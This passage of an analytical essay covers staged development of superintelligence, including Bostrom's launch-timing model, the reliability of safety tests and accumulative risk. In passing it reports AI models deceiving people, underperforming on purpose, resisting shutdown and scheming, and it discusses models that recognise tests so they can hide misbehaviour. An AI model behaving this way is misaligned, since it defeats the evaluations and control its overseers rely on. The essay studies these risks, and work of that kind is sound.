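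Commenters on the essay objected that the plan assumes success at its first step. Training rewards whatever the graders approve of, which may differ from what they want. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human graders could not tell the difference. Graders might similarly approve of alignment research that merely looks convincing. People can run a program to see whether it works, but checking whether a change makes a future AI more trustworthy is much harder. The author replied that people need to check only the first system in the chain, which would not be much more intelligent than they are.

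That reply makes the first system crucial, but later ones matter too. If each trustworthy system has a 5% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor, and nobody ever repairs the fault, the chance that the latest system is trustworthy is about 60% after ten generations and about 8% after fifty. If an untrustworthy system instead has a 50% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, because other systems or people catch the problem, the chance levels off at about 91%.

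These numbers are invented, but they show why the essay emphasises that partial alignment might lead to better alignment. Small steps are much safer if errors tend to shrink from one generation to the next than if they accumulate. But even a 9% chance of an untrustworthy system is intolerable once a system is strong enough to prevent repairs, because, as Yudkowsky says, an error is then permanent.

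### Whether good behaviour carries over

Both sides agree that developers can learn from weaker systems and will eventually take a step they cannot repeat. They disagree about whether an AI that behaves well while people can correct it will still behave well when they cannot.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour carries over to new situations. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which AI models learned to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, and then followed instructions about programming or in other languages. Carlsmith argues that people who treat each case of AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases of good behaviour. When he wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI pursuing strange long-term goals of its own. Most misbehaving models were trying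 to do something understandable, such as finish a task.

But those models did misbehave. Carlsmith's examples include deceiving people, underperforming on purpose and resisting shutdown. Written reasoning in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on scheming (an AI secretly working against its makers) also gave him a rather creepy impression of a strange, alien mind, though he is unsure how to interpret it.

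Training can also produce good behaviour for the wrong reason. An AI that aims to please its grader usually behaves just like one that aims to help its users, but they act differently when the grader makes mistakes or nobody is grading. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how much harm grading mistakes lead to, since an AI that has learned to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily try to take control.

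Testing also gets harder as models improve. In the same essay, Carlsmith points out that a persuasive enough AI might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and that one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computer systems. Developers would then have fewer safe situations in which to study each new model.

A model may also have a good record only because it is too weak to do much harm, and such a record is little evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. A developer could pass through many stages without an accident and become more confident each time, even as the models were losing the weakness that had prevented accidents.

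Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, cites growing evidence that current systems can do this, some of it from Anthropic, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intentions.

How much this matters depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the opportunities it takes to be real, and testers give it 100 opportunities. If it never recognises a test, the testers have about a one in 38,000 chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, the chance is 13%. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 90%, and the testers will probably conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Running the same tests on each new version would not help much if each version is better at recognising them.

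Some researchers expect warnings to arrive in time. Sam Marks, quoted in replies to Yudkowsky's essay, expects that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour in a model when staff began using it, wrote new tests and retrained it. But fixing every fault that tests reveal leaves the faults they miss, so a run of clean results can mean either that the model is safe or that the tests have stopped working. Better ways to see inside a model could help to tell these apart, because they would not rely on observing it misbehave.

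People who think Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the danger may still want the means to slow down. The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised their book, wrote in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow AI development in the future would be extremely valuable.

### Bostrom's timing model

If the last step cannot be split up, people can still choose when to take it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the danger of launching too early against the deaths that occur while people wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He likens the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

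The calculation counts only people alive now and assumes they have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch, everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, people live longer on average with a launch as long as the risk of failure is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

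Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ the rate after success (about 0.0007), and g the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is when the risk falls to:

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Waiting a year is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of failure by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss the benefits. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times, with the risk at launch calculated from the formula.

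| Risk removed by a year of research | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast and nearly pointless if it is very slow. The same principle applied in the forest example, where waiting was worthwhile only because the owner learned something.

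Other assumptions change the best wait by a limited amount. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 10% of it each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value future years 3% less for each year of delay. It falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now.

### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom's more detailed version divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, so safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its makers hold it back. Researchers can then study it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, so Bostrom expects progress to be rapid at first and then slow down.

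In one of his scenarios, the capable system already exists, and research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The last column of the table follows from these rates.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
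| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Each of these pauses ends exactly when research slows to its next rate, so the results depend heavily on the assumed rates, which are not based on data. A smaller or longer burst of progress would change the best pause.

When people can also choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan in the model is often to reach the second period sooner. If the system would normally take ten years to build and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan skips the ten years entirely and launches after a 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

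This conclusion holds only if the burst of progress would be just as large however little work came before it, which seems doubtful. Researchers who had spent ten years developing tests and monitoring tools would probably learn more in the first few months than researchers who had none ready. The American reactor programme also shows the risk of building at full size before finishing tests of the emergency systems.

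### Repeated tests

In the last version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time research has removed another 20% of the risk, the makers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five. The makers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, instead of choosing a date beforehand.

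By the first test, research has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the estimate falls to about 24%, and a second pass lowers it to about 13%. Without any tests, the estimate would be 32% by then. On the slower schedule above, the makers would get only about four tests in the first six years.

Bostrom finds that testing helps in all eight of his scenarios, though it doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. The overall gain ranges from 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains mostly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather weak.

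The more serious problem is the model's assumption that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. This may not hold for a system that can recognise tests. If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, the estimated risk after two passes should stay at 32% instead of falling to 13%. Makers who still trusted the tests would launch a system more than twice as dangerous as they thought. The value of the whole approach therefore depends on the same unsettled question as the reply to Yudkowsky. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

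### Objections to the model

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Many of them care about future generations and what happens to humanity after their deaths. Häggström thinks most people would be astonished to hear that living to 1,000 was worth even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

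Bostrom says that he has left out the interests of future people, and that other factors would matter in an overall judgement. Including future people could change the results enormously. If the aim is only for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths are no longer a reason to hurry, and the danger in waiting is that some other disaster destroys humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 10% of it a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk fell to about 0.9%, after some 38 years instead of nine. Research might not keep up that pace for so long, but the choice of whom to count matters more here than any of Bostrom's other adjustments.

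An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), included other threats to humanity's survival and still found that risks of a few per cent could be rational to take. This surprised Binder, who worried that selfish actors would accept far higher risks.

Averages also don't show who benefits. Bostrom notes that the probability of failure can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Judged by average remaining life alone, killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% a life of 1,400 years is slightly better than doing nothing, because 3% of 1,400 is 42 years and the average person now has 40 years left. Few people would accept that trade, so a longer average life cannot be the only thing that matters.

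Bostrom's assumption of a single launch matters most for staging. He acknowledges that the transition may really happen through many smaller advances, and expects the main considerations to carry over. But if a weaker AI could deliver many of the medical benefits, people would have less reason to hurry the last step. And if an AI gained dangerous powers before the official launch, through internal use or an escape, the planned pause would begin too late.

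Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, move work into military programmes or less careful countries, build up an overhang, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when rivals catch up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months. If several developers are close together, a pause of 1.3 years would need an agreement among them or their governments.

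### Losing control without a failure

All of these arguments concern a moment when an AI could take control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, weaker trust in institutions, economic disruption and new security weaknesses. None of these would threaten civilisation by itself, but together they could leave society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, as opposed to the decisive risk of a sudden takeover.

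Staging could make this kind of risk harder to notice, because the review at each gate normally covers only one system or one step. Suppose that each year people hand over to AI a tenth of the important decisions they can still make for themselves. Each step might pass a careful review, since the AI makes those decisions well and people keep most of the control. After twenty years, people could make only about 12% of the original decisions without AI. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT-2, when the fourth version looked like a small improvement over the third.

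The handover could be hard to reverse long before it was complete. Companies that had dismissed the staff who did the work could not quickly replace them, and a country that returned to slower human decisions might fall behind its rivals. Nobody would have taken control by force, and there might be no accident for investigators to study. Carlsmith allows for something similar in his work on first critical tries. He describes four kinds of decisive advantage, one of which belongs to a single AI that could take over alone, while others come from the combined power of many AIs.

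A gate could catch some of this if it measured the total change since a fixed date as well as the change since the last step. Regulators could, for example, require hospitals, banks and power companies to show each year that they can still operate for a week without AI. Such exercises would cost money and would not test whether a superintelligence was trustworthy, but they would show whether people could still go back to working without AI.

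A long pause before the last step would not remove accumulative risk, because people would keep using the AI they already had. Similarly, Bostrom argues that AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, deploy huge numbers of armed drones or provoke a war. In his scenario with a 20% starting risk, doubling the death rate during the pause would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. But this calculation leaves out the time a pause gives governments to deal with these dangers directly. Some of the social damage that Kasirzadeh describes may also be easier to repair while the AI involved is still weak.
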